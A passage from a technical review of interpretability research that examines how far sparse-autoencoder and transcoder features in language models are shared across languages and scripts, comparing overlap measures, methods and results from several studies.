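These problems push the results in different directions. A narrow dictionary can exaggerate sharing by merging directions, while a wide one can hide it through splitting and absorption. Reporting more examples of features that respond in several languages doesn't help, because all of these dictionaries can supply examples. The same goes for images and text, where a dictionary can split a concept by modality or merge two overlapping directions. A claim that features are multilingual or multimodal should pass these checks:

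- Width: repeat the count at several widths, and report the number of live features each time. A real difference between two models should not reverse when both dictionaries get wider.
- Misses: take a random sample of features and record how often each one fails to respond to its concept in each language or in images. Where a feature fails, use a probe to find out whether another feature has absorbed the concept.
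- Frequency: train on balanced amounts of each language, or of images and text, or at least compare concepts that are equally common in the training data.
- Random starting points: train several autoencoders and report how many of the shared features return.
- Random models: run the same analysis on a model with random weights, and on one that keeps its trained embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also suggests partly trained models and models with only some blocks randomised, which can help show where an effect comes from.
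- Unrelated inputs: compare translations with unrelated sentences in the same pair of languages, and matching images and captions with mismatched ones. This catches features that respond to almost everything.
- Interventions: find a feature using one language or modality, then change it while the model processes another. The effect should follow the concept, and an equally active but unrelated feature should not produce it.

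## How much is shared across languages

If a model represents a bridge the same way in every language, most of the features active on an English passage about a bridge should also be active on its French and Chinese translations. Published figures for this overlap range from 1% to 96%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted, which layer they examined and what text they used.

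### One question in three languages

The most detailed example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features that contributed to each answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which helps predict the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones.

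The model processes all three prompts in much the same way. Early features on the word for "small" respond to the idea of size. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, features in the middle layers respond to the request for an opposite. Together these activate features that promote words for "large". Other features respond to the prompt's language, for instance to an opening quotation mark in French text, and determine which language's word for "large" the model writes.

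To test this account, the team replaced one group of features at a time with a group from a different prompt:

| What they replaced | Where | Replacement | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation, "opposite of" | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym of" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| The word "small" | Early features on "small", "petit" or "小" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
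| The language | First few layers, last token | Features that track another language | The same answer in the other language |

The first two replacements are good evidence of sharing, because features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. If the model had a separate French mechanism for opposites, English synonym features should not have been able to replace it. But the synonym features were made six times as active as on their own prompt, and the answer changed only at about four times. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this doesn't show what the features do at their ordinary strength.

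Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified diagram of all three. A feature can therefore be active in every language while contributing much more in some than in others. Counting only the features that stay in all three diagrams, rather than all those active on the three prompts, halves the proportion that is shared.

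The example is also favourable, because the published cases are successes, and the team estimates that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. One important step, from the request for an opposite to the features for "large", seems to work by changing what the model attends to, which the method cannot trace.

### Overlap between translated paragraphs

A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, Lindsey and colleagues listed the features that were active anywhere in each version, then calculated

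overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

Jaccard similarity is the number of features active in both language versions of a paragraph, divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The baseline is the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

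Features near the start and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. This fits the layers' tasks, since the first layers receive tokens in a particular language and the last ones have to choose them. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for languages with different alphabets, which is relevant to whether sharing depends on meaning or script.

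Each model needs its own dictionary, so differences between the dictionaries could account for some of the gap between models. The measure also ignores how strongly a feature is active and how much of a paragraph it is active in, so a feature that responds weakly to one word in each paragraph counts as fully shared, just like one that is strongly active throughout both.

A shared feature can affect some languages more than others. Haiku's multilingual features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English words than on their translations, and other languages depend more on features that promote a word in one language. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models "think in English". Schut and colleagues found that models favour English representations, while Wendler and colleagues found multilingual representations that were closest to English. The Haiku results fit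 Wendler and colleagues' description better, with English as the default for output.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Words for "large" are easy to translate, but grammar differs much more between languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical categories. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of the network.

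They measured a feature's importance by its effect on a probe. The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection with grammatical labels for every word. For each concept in each language, the team trained a linear probe to detect that concept from the model's activations. They then estimated how far the probe's score would change if a feature's activation went from its value on one input, *f*, to its value on a contrasting input, *f*′:

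effect ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the feature) × (*f*′ − *f*)

The slope can vary between the two values, so they sampled it at ten points between them. This estimate takes much less computation than running the model again for every feature. They then kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language and compared the lists.

The lists overlapped by up to 50%. Two random lists of 32 from a dictionary of about 33,000 features would share only 0.03 features on average, so chance cannot explain this. A stricter baseline is the overlap between the multilingual features of different concepts, which averaged 13.9%. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with the same word or ending. Some of these features may therefore represent a combination of categories that often occur together rather than a single category.

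The number of languages in which each feature was influential roughly followed a power law, with most features influential in only a few languages and a handful in nearly all of them. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the team removed every feature that was among the most influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which was close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features supplies most of the grammatical information that the probes use.

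A probe can use information that the model does not use. To check for this, Brinkmann and colleagues changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, usually without changing the other categories. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough. Some features with a large effect on the probe also had little effect on the translation, so the overlap between lists is an imperfect guide to what the model uses to generate text.

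The dictionary may also have inflated the overlap, because it was trained mostly on English text and had little chance to learn separate features for other languages. Replacing Llama's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 93% of the model's predictive performance in English (measured against deleting the activations), but only 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. The missing part could contain grammar specific to those languages. The cutoff at 32, however, lowers the measured overlap, because a feature that ranks 20th in one language and 40th in another counts as unshared.

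### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Llama and Aya differ in more than their languages, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models and varied only the mix of languages in the training text. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, with German, French, Arabic and Chinese sharing the rest equally. They trained another model on text with no English. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which removes the bias towards English that affects Brinkmann and colleagues' dictionaries.

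They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If *p*ₗ is the fraction of the feature's active sequences that are in language *l*, the score is

*H* = −Σₗ *p*ₗ ln *p*ₗ / ln 5

| Share of activity in the five languages | Score |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.48 |
| 20% each | 1 |

Very high and very low scores are easy to interpret, but scores in between are not. For example, a feature with 80% of its activity in one language scores higher than one that two languages share equally.

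In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model without English followed the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't require English or any dominant language. This is the clearest evidence that sharing is more than other languages borrowing an English representation. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call it a fundamental property of the architecture. That claim is too strong, because their four-layer models had the same general design but showed no such rise and fall.

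In the last layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in a single language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made words in the new language much more likely, although the model usually needed further changes to produce exactly the right word. This resembles the language swap in Haiku, but these models did not consistently have the early features that tracked the language there.

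The model's use of multilingual features also depended on the kind of word it was predicting. For words that carry meaning, as after "I prefer drinking tea to drinking", it relied on multilingual groups of features in its middle layers, even when 90% of its training text was English. It relied mostly on features for one language when the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece". The same model could therefore look less multilingual when tested on text full of prepositions and articles than on a list of nouns.

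The score does not account for what a feature responds to, a limitation that the translated paragraphs avoid, so a feature for commas would score close to 1. In layer 0, many features respond mainly to one token but also to unrelated tokens in other languages, perhaps because the dictionary is too small to give each token its own feature. These features look multilingual when every activation counts. Harrasse and colleagues therefore used only the 100 sequences on which each feature was most active. This lowered the scores, most noticeably in the earliest layers.

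They also report that features specific to one language overlap with those specific to another by 77% to 89%, but this shouldn't count as evidence for sharing, because their stated definition cannot produce figures that high. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if each supplies exactly half of those sequences, so the overlap should be close to zero.

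Even a model with a well-developed shared region can lack a concept in a particular language, and average scores can hide such gaps. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English text failed to activate a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic when English made up 50% of the training text, and adding it artificially to the 90% model restored the correct answer.

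### Features that belong to one language

Other researchers have searched for the opposite kind of feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* examined about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, using dictionaries for the output of every MLP layer and text in 15 languages. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to meet three conditions:

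- It was active on more than 10% of the tokens in that language.
- It was active in at least 98% of the examples in that language.
- No other language activated it even half as often.

The search found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared by several languages. Together they make up only 0.05% of the dictionaries, so the counts don't show that about half of the model's features are shared. The first two conditions exclude nearly all features about a particular subject. A Golden Gate Bridge feature could respond equally well in all 15 languages and still not appear in either count, because very few sentences mention the bridge.

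The same conditions probably explain why findings about layers seem to conflict. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, whereas the early features in Haiku were highly specific to one language. A feature that is active in 98% of sentences is likely to respond to something very common, such as punctuation, which an early layer can detect without processing the sentence's meaning. Most early features in a complete dictionary respond to particular tokens, which usually belong to particular languages.

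Counting how many of each language's specific features were active identified the language of a text almost as accurately as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. According to the study's summary of related work, Deng and colleagues (2025) found similar results in the residual stream. They ranked features by how much more active each was in one language than in the rest, and removing the highest-ranked ones mainly reduced the model's performance in that language.

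Results were less clear-cut on a reasoning test, in which the model chose between two possible answers about what a pronoun refers to. When the researchers suppressed the Japanese features in every layer, accuracy in English fell from 81% to 52%, which is close to guessing. Suppressing the French features in every layer left English accuracy unchanged. When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy barely changed in most cases. Features that are active mainly in one language can therefore affect performance in others, at least when many are suppressed at once.

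A model can have language-specific features and still share concepts across languages. Haiku, for example, combined a shared feature for the subject with a feature for the language in the "small" prompts. Language-specific features would be evidence against sharing only if they represented the same concepts separately in each language, and features that are active in 98% of sentences are too general to show that.

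### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

Informal language is a harder case than size or grammatical number, because slang depends on culture and rarely translates word for word. For *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that used the same words literally and as slang. "Fire", for example, can mean flames or something excellent, and the Russian word for "gun" can mean a hit. Because each word appeared in both senses, a feature could not separate literal from slang uses by detecting the word alone.

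The team ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT and gave each feature a score:

score = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

They ranked the features separately for each language and compared the three lists of the top 100.

| Layer | In all three lists | In exactly two | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 32 | 209 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 210 |

About a tenth of each list was common to all three languages. This shared core is small, but larger than chance would produce. When the team shuffled the "slang" and "literal" labels 10,000 times and repeated the ranking, the resulting lists had 0.74 features in common on average and never more than 7.

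The shared core may be larger than the lists suggest. The Hebrew sentences used just 18 different slang words and the Russian ones 15, compared with 130 in English. With so few words, a feature for the slang sense of a single Russian word could easily reach the Russian top 100 and be counted as specific to Russian, even though it doesn't represent Russian informality in general. Using more slang words would show how many of the 210 unshared features represent single words.

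Steering gives stronger support for a shared representation. Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the 10 shared features at layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream while the model completed sentences. This made the text less formal in all three languages, and in six others that were not used to select the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Steering with random features did not have the same effect. When asked for an opinion of a film, the steered model used Russian slang in Russian and Hebrew slang in Hebrew, and did not translate English expressions.

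A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation 0.62 in the four languages that people checked). The results also favored English, since about 10% of the steered completions switched language, mostly to English, and many of the shared features promoted English tokens. Still, ten features out of a dictionary of 131,072 changed the tone of text in languages from several families, so an effect can be widely shared even when the lists overlap little.

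### The same maths problem in six languages

The models in these studies are hard to compare because the studies used different methods. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) applied the same procedure to five models. Each model solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream during these solutions, with up to 128 features active at a time. They then measured what fraction of those 128 were active in both languages of a pair.

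This fraction is higher than the Jaccard similarity for the same data. If two solutions each activate 128 features and share 64, the fraction is 50%, but the Jaccard similarity is 64/192, or 33%. The table converts the reported fractions to Jaccard similarity and adds the amount of training data per layer, calculated from Bogdanov and Huang's totals.

| Model | Layers | Training vectors per layer | Fraction shared | Approximate Jaccard similarity |
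|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15–30 | 122,000 | 87–96% | 77–92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21–34 | 387,000 | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% | 6–8%, rising to 33–45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–26 | 252,000 | Much the same as Qwen3-4B | Much the same as Qwen3-4B |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 59,000 | 1–17% | 1–9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11–27 | 46,000 | 4–6% | 2–3% |

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that sharing depends strongly on the model and its architecture, but the amount of data used to train the autoencoders may also explain some of the difference. The autoencoders for the two models with the least sharing had the least training data, because those models solved the fewest problems in all six languages. An autoencoder with 12,288 features and 46,000 training examples may not learn general features at all. Data cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma's autoencoder had less than either Qwen model's and Gemma showed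 far more sharing.

The low figure for Llama-3.2-3B looks odd beside the overlap of up to 50% that Brinkmann and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, but the two studies differed in method as well as in which model from the family they used. Brinkmann and colleagues compared only the features that mattered most for one grammatical concept, whereas Bogdanov and Huang compared all the features active at a given point in the text. Bogdanov and Huang also had each model solve the maths problems afresh in every language, so the solutions were not translations of each other. They aligned the solutions by counting tokens back from the end, so 50 tokens before the end, the English text might be at the step of adding two prices while the Russian text is still at a multiplication. Even a model with perfectly shared concepts would show little overlap at such a point. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem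 by pooling the features from a whole paragraph.

High overlap can be equally misleading, because correct solutions to a maths problem tend to contain the same digits and symbols in all six languages, and all end by stating an answer. Features for the digit 7, an equals sign or the approach of the answer would count as shared even though they don't represent a concept that the model has translated. Gemma's 96% could include many of these. A comparison with solutions to different problems, like the unrelated paragraphs in the Haiku study, would show how much of the overlap depends on what the problem is about.

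Bogdanov and Huang ran a related check by intervening on the model. They replaced the values of features active in both languages in one solution with the values from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Values from the same problem in another language should change the predictions less than values from a different problem. With the ordinary dictionaries, this was true in 71% of the checks. In the rest, the shared features apparently carried little information specific to the problem, as one would expect if they mostly tracked the form of a solution.

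The study also shows that the measured overlap depends on the dictionary. The researchers trained a second set of autoencoders with an added loss term that rewarded similar features for the same problem in different languages. The fraction of features shared rose to 16–69% in Qwen and 9–39% in Phi, although the models themselves had not changed. In Qwen, swapping the values of shared features then disturbed the model less at all 25 layers tested, so the new dictionaries seem to have found structure that the model uses. In Gemma, the swaps became more disruptive at all 16 layers. In Llama, they became less disruptive at only 7 of 17 layers, even though a standard measure of similarity between the languages' activations had risen sharply. A higher overlap score therefore does not guarantee that the shared features do the same job in each language.

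### The same measures on neurons

Lindsey, Brinkmann, Harrasse and their colleagues measured overlap only for features, so their results don't show whether neurons are shared less across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it applied an older version of its entropy method to the neurons of the same models.

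In Llama 3.2 1B, features identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, while neurons did so poorly. Suppressing one language's neurons also had less isolated effects than suppressing its features. In Gemma 2, however, neurons and features identified languages about equally well. The comparison covers language-specific units, so it doesn't show whether features are better than neurons at representing one concept in many languages.

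Features and neurons needed different selection rules. The original method, which Tang and colleagues developed for neurons, discards rarely active units by setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of activation frequency. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron has to be active on 50.5% of tokens to pass. The same percentile for sparse autoencoder features is 0.07%, which would exclude almost nothing, so the researchers replaced the rule with the conditions listed earlier. The neuron method also always selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and some of those respond to several languages.

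The same difference in frequency would distort a simple measurement of overlap. If units are active at random with probability *p*, the expected Jaccard similarity between two unrelated texts is about *p* / (2 − *p*). This is 18% for neurons that are active 30% of the time and 0.05% for features that are active 0.1% of the time. Neurons would therefore look far more multilingual than features even if neither represented any concepts, so only the increase over the similarity between unrelated texts would be informative.

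The study may also overstate how much is shared, because it counts a neuron in Llama as active when its gate is positive and ignores the sign of the activation. A neuron's activation might be positive for English and negative for Korean, and the study would still count it as a single unit shared by both languages.

Some older evidence suggests that neurons can be multilingual too. Brinkmann and colleagues report that Stanczak and colleagues (2022) found that probes for the same grammatical concept in different languages often rely on the same neurons in mBERT and XLM-R, two earlier multilingual models. Brinkmann and colleagues chose features instead because changing a neuron often also affects unrelated concepts. But Brinkmann and colleagues use "neuron" for an entry of any hidden vector, so the 2022 finding may concern coordinates rather than the units inside an MLP layer. If it does hold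 for MLP neurons, features and neurons would differ more in how much else they respond to than in whether they cross languages.

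## Whether shared features follow meaning or script

Languages that share an alphabet also share spellings. "Animal" is spelled the same in English, French and Spanish, and a tokenizer can give it the same token in all three. A feature that is active in all three languages may therefore detect a string of letters rather than a concept. Script also affects model performance. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) summarises earlier work in which multilingual models transferred well between languages with the same script, but improved little or got worse when the scripts differed.

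The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active in several scripts, so shared spelling can't explain it. But translation changes words and grammar as well as script, so a fairer test keeps the sentence the same and changes only the script. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. One concludes that features represent meaning ahead of script, and the other that models encode script ahead of linguistic structure.

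### One Serbian sentence in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing the words. "Dobar dan" (good day) becomes "Добар дан", which a tokenizer splits into entirely different tokens. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, through five Gemma 3 models. Karne tested three or four layers per model with dictionaries of 65,536 features, and again measured Jaccard similarity, here at the last token of each sentence.

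Averaged over all models and layers, the overlap between the two scripts was 58% for the same sentence and 28% for unrelated sentences. Unrelated sentences can still end with the same token, such as a full stop.

The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 50% | 54% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
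| Paraphrase, same script | 61% | 55% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrase, other script | 49% | 47% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| Unrelated, same script | 48% | 35% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Unrelated, other script | 42% | 32% | 25% | 23% | 21% |

Karne concludes that changing a sentence's script alters its active features less than rewording it does. This is true of the three larger models, but in the smallest model rewording alters the features less, and at 1B the two changes have about the same effect. The strictest test compares a sentence with a paraphrase in the other script, so that neither the wording nor the letters match. Such paraphrases share more features with the original than unrelated sentences do, and the gap grows with model size from 7 points to 26. Differences between the dictionaries may explain part of this trend, but it is large enough that larger models probably do depend less on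 script.

Thirty sentences is a small sample. Karne's study of 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases also included Serbian versions in both scripts, and covered every layer of the 27B model with a narrower dictionary. Feature overlap was 73% between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence, but only 50% between the Cyrillic version and its Russian translation, which uses the same alphabet. If features mainly followed letters, the Russian sentence should have been the closer match. In Llama 3.1 8B, overlap between the two scripts was only 48%, but changing the script still reduced overlap less than any other change tested. The Cyrillic versions also had about 15% more tokens, but differences in length explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

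### How LAPE selects neurons and features

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) began with a narrower set of units, the neurons and features that are active mainly in one language, and asked what they respond to. They found the neurons using language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) and tested on LLaMA-2 and BLOOM.

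For each unit, LAPE takes *P*ₖ, the share of tokens in language *k* on which the unit is active. It then rescales these shares to add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

*p*ₖ = *P*ₖ / Σₗ *P*ₗ

LAPE = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

A low value means that the unit's activity is concentrated in few languages. With three languages, the calculation works out like this:

| Active on Hindi tokens | English | Russian | LAPE |
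|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 |
| 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.51 |

The last two units have the same score, although the last is hardly ever active, so LAPE also needs the 95th-percentile frequency filter described earlier. Verma and colleagues assigned each neuron in the most selective 1% to every language in which it passed that threshold.

SAE-LAPE, from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applies the same entropy to features but replaces the percentile filter with the three conditions described earlier. The third condition limits how active a feature can be in other languages, and Verma and colleagues loosened that limit from half the feature's rate in its most active language to 80%. A feature active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 30% of Marathi tokens has a ratio of 75%, so it would have counted as shared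 under the original limit but counts as specific to Hindi under theirs.

Neither method can distinguish a language from its script. A neuron that detects the letters of Devanagari, the script of both Hindi and Marathi, would be active only on those two of the study's 11 languages. Its entropy would be at most 0.69, compared with a maximum of 2.40 for all 11, so it would look strongly tied to language even if it responded only to the script.

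### Hindi in Latin letters

To separate meaning from script, Verma and colleagues romanised the nine languages in their sample that don't use Latin letters, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. They made one version with accents and one without, reran the selection on each, and compared the resulting lists of units.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the lists of selected units for the original and romanised text typically overlapped by less than 30%. Romanised text also shared almost no selected units with English, so the model did not simply treat it as English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi replaced most of the units on its list. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which keeps the letters and tokens the same, changed the lists much less. They still overlapped by around 60%, and often by more than 70% for languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Japanese. The selected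 units evidently depend more on which characters and words are present than on their order.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of script, because a unit can drop off a language's list even if its response to that language stays the same. For example, a neuron that is active on Hindi in either script may also become active on Marathi and Urdu once they are in Latin letters, which raises its entropy above the cutoff. The study's results suggest that this happens. Its later experiments include a group of English neurons that were selected in the original run but not in the romanised one, even though the English text was the same in both. A more direct test would keep the original list and measure how often those units are active on romanised text.

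Karne raises another objection, that romanised text is largely synthetic, so it changes how natural the text is along with its script. If a model can't understand the romanised version, low overlap says little about how it represents meaning. Verma and colleagues answer this by having the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations by their similarity to a reference, with higher numbers better:

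| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, original | Romanised | Llama 3 8B, original | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The answer works for Russian in the larger model, which translates the romanised text almost as well as the original. It doesn't work for Korean, or for most languages in the 1B model, which produced the main results. The average overlap also rose from about 11% in the 1B model to about 25% in the 8B model. That is still low, as Verma and colleagues stress, but the increase is consistent with Karne's finding that larger models depend less on script.

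### Neurons and features in the same test

Few studies put neurons and features through the same test. If neurons mixed language with script and features separated them, romanising the text should have changed the neuron lists much more than the feature lists. In Llama 3.2 1B it did not:

| Comparison | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Original and romanised text | Mostly below 30% | Mostly below 30% |
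| Romanised text and English | Near zero | Near zero |
| Original and romanised text, by layer | Rises to about 30% near layer 9 | Low in every layer |
| Original and shuffled text | Moderate to high in all languages | High for distinctive scripts, lower for several languages in Latin letters |

Where features and neurons differ, features are slightly more sensitive to how the text is written. The difference by layer is weak evidence, though, because the original SAE-LAPE search found only 540 language-specific features in this model, or about two per language in each layer. The looser rule admits more, but adding or dropping one feature can greatly change an overlap calculated from a handful. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap rose in the middle layers for both features and neurons, and features were also stable under shuffling. The Gemma dictionaries come from mainly English text, so they are hardly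 a better basis for comparison.

The neuron results also have a weakness, because Verma and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero. Both models have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, so a neuron with strong negative activations on Hindi would count as inactive for Hindi. Selecting neurons separately for positive and negative activations might produce a different list.

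The team also tested how well each unit's average activation in a language predicted that language's family, syntax and sound system. For neurons and features alike, units that stayed on both lists after romanisation predicted these properties better than units on only one. So some units chosen for being tied to a language keep responding when the script changes, and those carry more information about the language itself.

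### Changing the selected neurons

Verma and colleagues also intervened on the neurons, but not on the features. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages for English. They measured the effect by dividing perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) after the change by perplexity before it, so a ratio above 1 means worse predictions.

| Hindi neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
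|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Selected only in Devanagari | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

The altered model often switched from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict, so the ratio of 0.31 is not a real improvement. Neurons tied to Devanagari therefore help keep the model writing in Hindi.

It is much less clear which group matters more. The paper's main text concludes that neurons unaffected by changes of script or word order are the most important for generating text, while its appendix concludes that neurons not tied to script are unimportant. The results for the two Llama models fit the appendix better, and those for Gemma fit neither well. The intervention is also a poor test of neurons that work across languages, because swapping a neuron's Hindi and English averages has little effect when the two are similar, even if the model relies on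 that neuron.

The result was clearer in the shuffling experiment, where zeroing the neurons selected in both normal and shuffled text raised Llama 3.2 1B's Hindi perplexity by a factor of 2.8. The model also began to mix scripts within single words. In one case it wrote the name "Lockwood" with the first letter in Devanagari and the rest in Latin.

### How both results can be true

Karne compares every feature active at the end of a sentence, most of which may be unrelated to its language, whereas Verma and colleagues compare only units selected because their activity depends on the language. Overlap could therefore be high in the first group even if there is almost none in the second.

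Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 20 features in each script, 18 that respond to content or grammar and 2 that respond to the script. Of the 18, 16 are the same in both versions.

| Features | Active on Latin version | Active on Cyrillic version | Active on both | Active on either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and grammar | 18 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| Script | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
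| All | 20 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 67% |

Karne's method would correctly give 67% for this model, close to the 65% measured at 27B, but a method that selected only the script features would just as correctly give 0%.

Karne's baselines allow an estimate of how many active features respond to script alone. Two unrelated sentences should share those features only if they are in the same script. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of *J* share a fraction 2*J* / (1 + *J*) of their members. In the 270M model, this gives 65% for unrelated sentences in the same script and 59% for those in different scripts, so roughly 6% of the active features follow the script. In the 27B model, the difference is less than one percentage point. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, and it applies only to the last token at a few layers. It suggests that script features are a small minority there,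 and that most of the features lost when a sentence changes script are not simple detectors of an alphabet.

Verma and colleagues' title is therefore too broad for their evidence. They show that units chosen for their link to a language are mostly tied to its written form, but not that models process everything in a language separately for each script. Karne's studies measured only features, so they don't answer the question for neurons. They also don't answer it for languages whose second script is rare or artificial. A good check would be to swap the methods, running SAE-LAPE on Serbian in both alphabets and measuring the overlap of all active features, and of all active neurons, between Hindi and romanised Hindi.

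### Separate signals for meaning and script

Experiments that don't depend on a dictionary also suggest that models represent content and script partly separately. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) took the internal vectors for a word such as "elephant" from a translation prompt and inserted them into a prompt about a different word. They then measured how likely the model was to answer with the Italian for "elephant". In Gemma 2 9B, the results were nearly identical whether the original word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. The experiment used simple words, not whole sentences. But Verma and colleagues found little overlap for the same kind of text, romanised Hindi, in a closely related model, so a concept can have the same effect in both scripts even when the language-tied units differ.

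The choice of script seems to happen late in the network. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could barely distinguish Hindi and Arabic in their original scripts from romanised versions in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. Adding the average difference between the scripts to the residual stream switched the script of the model's answers and largely kept their meaning. They also traced the choice to a few attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. When they copied the activity of five heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised Hindi, the model answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying five randomly chosen heads never had this effect. The reverse switch was less reliable, because no small group of heads was responsible for Latin output.

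Even so, a particular feature may not activate on its concept in every script. In Karne's larger study, the features that often missed Serbian content missed more of it in Cyrillic than in Latin script, but only deep in the network. At layer 16 of the 27B model, they missed about 21% of cases in either script. At layer 53, they missed 26% in Latin and 35% in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

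The same features were active on Russian, so the Cyrillic alphabet itself can't be the obstacle. Karne suggests that the features work less well on text that was rare in the model's training data. Serbian makes up under 0.3% of web pages, against 6–7% for Russian, and only about 30% of Serbian use is estimated to be in Cyrillic. Some of the misses are due to faulty labels. In a sample of 60 that Karne checked by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. But both scripts were tested with the same labels and sentences, so faulty labels alone don't explain why Cyrillic does worse.

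## Whether image features are clearer than vision neurons

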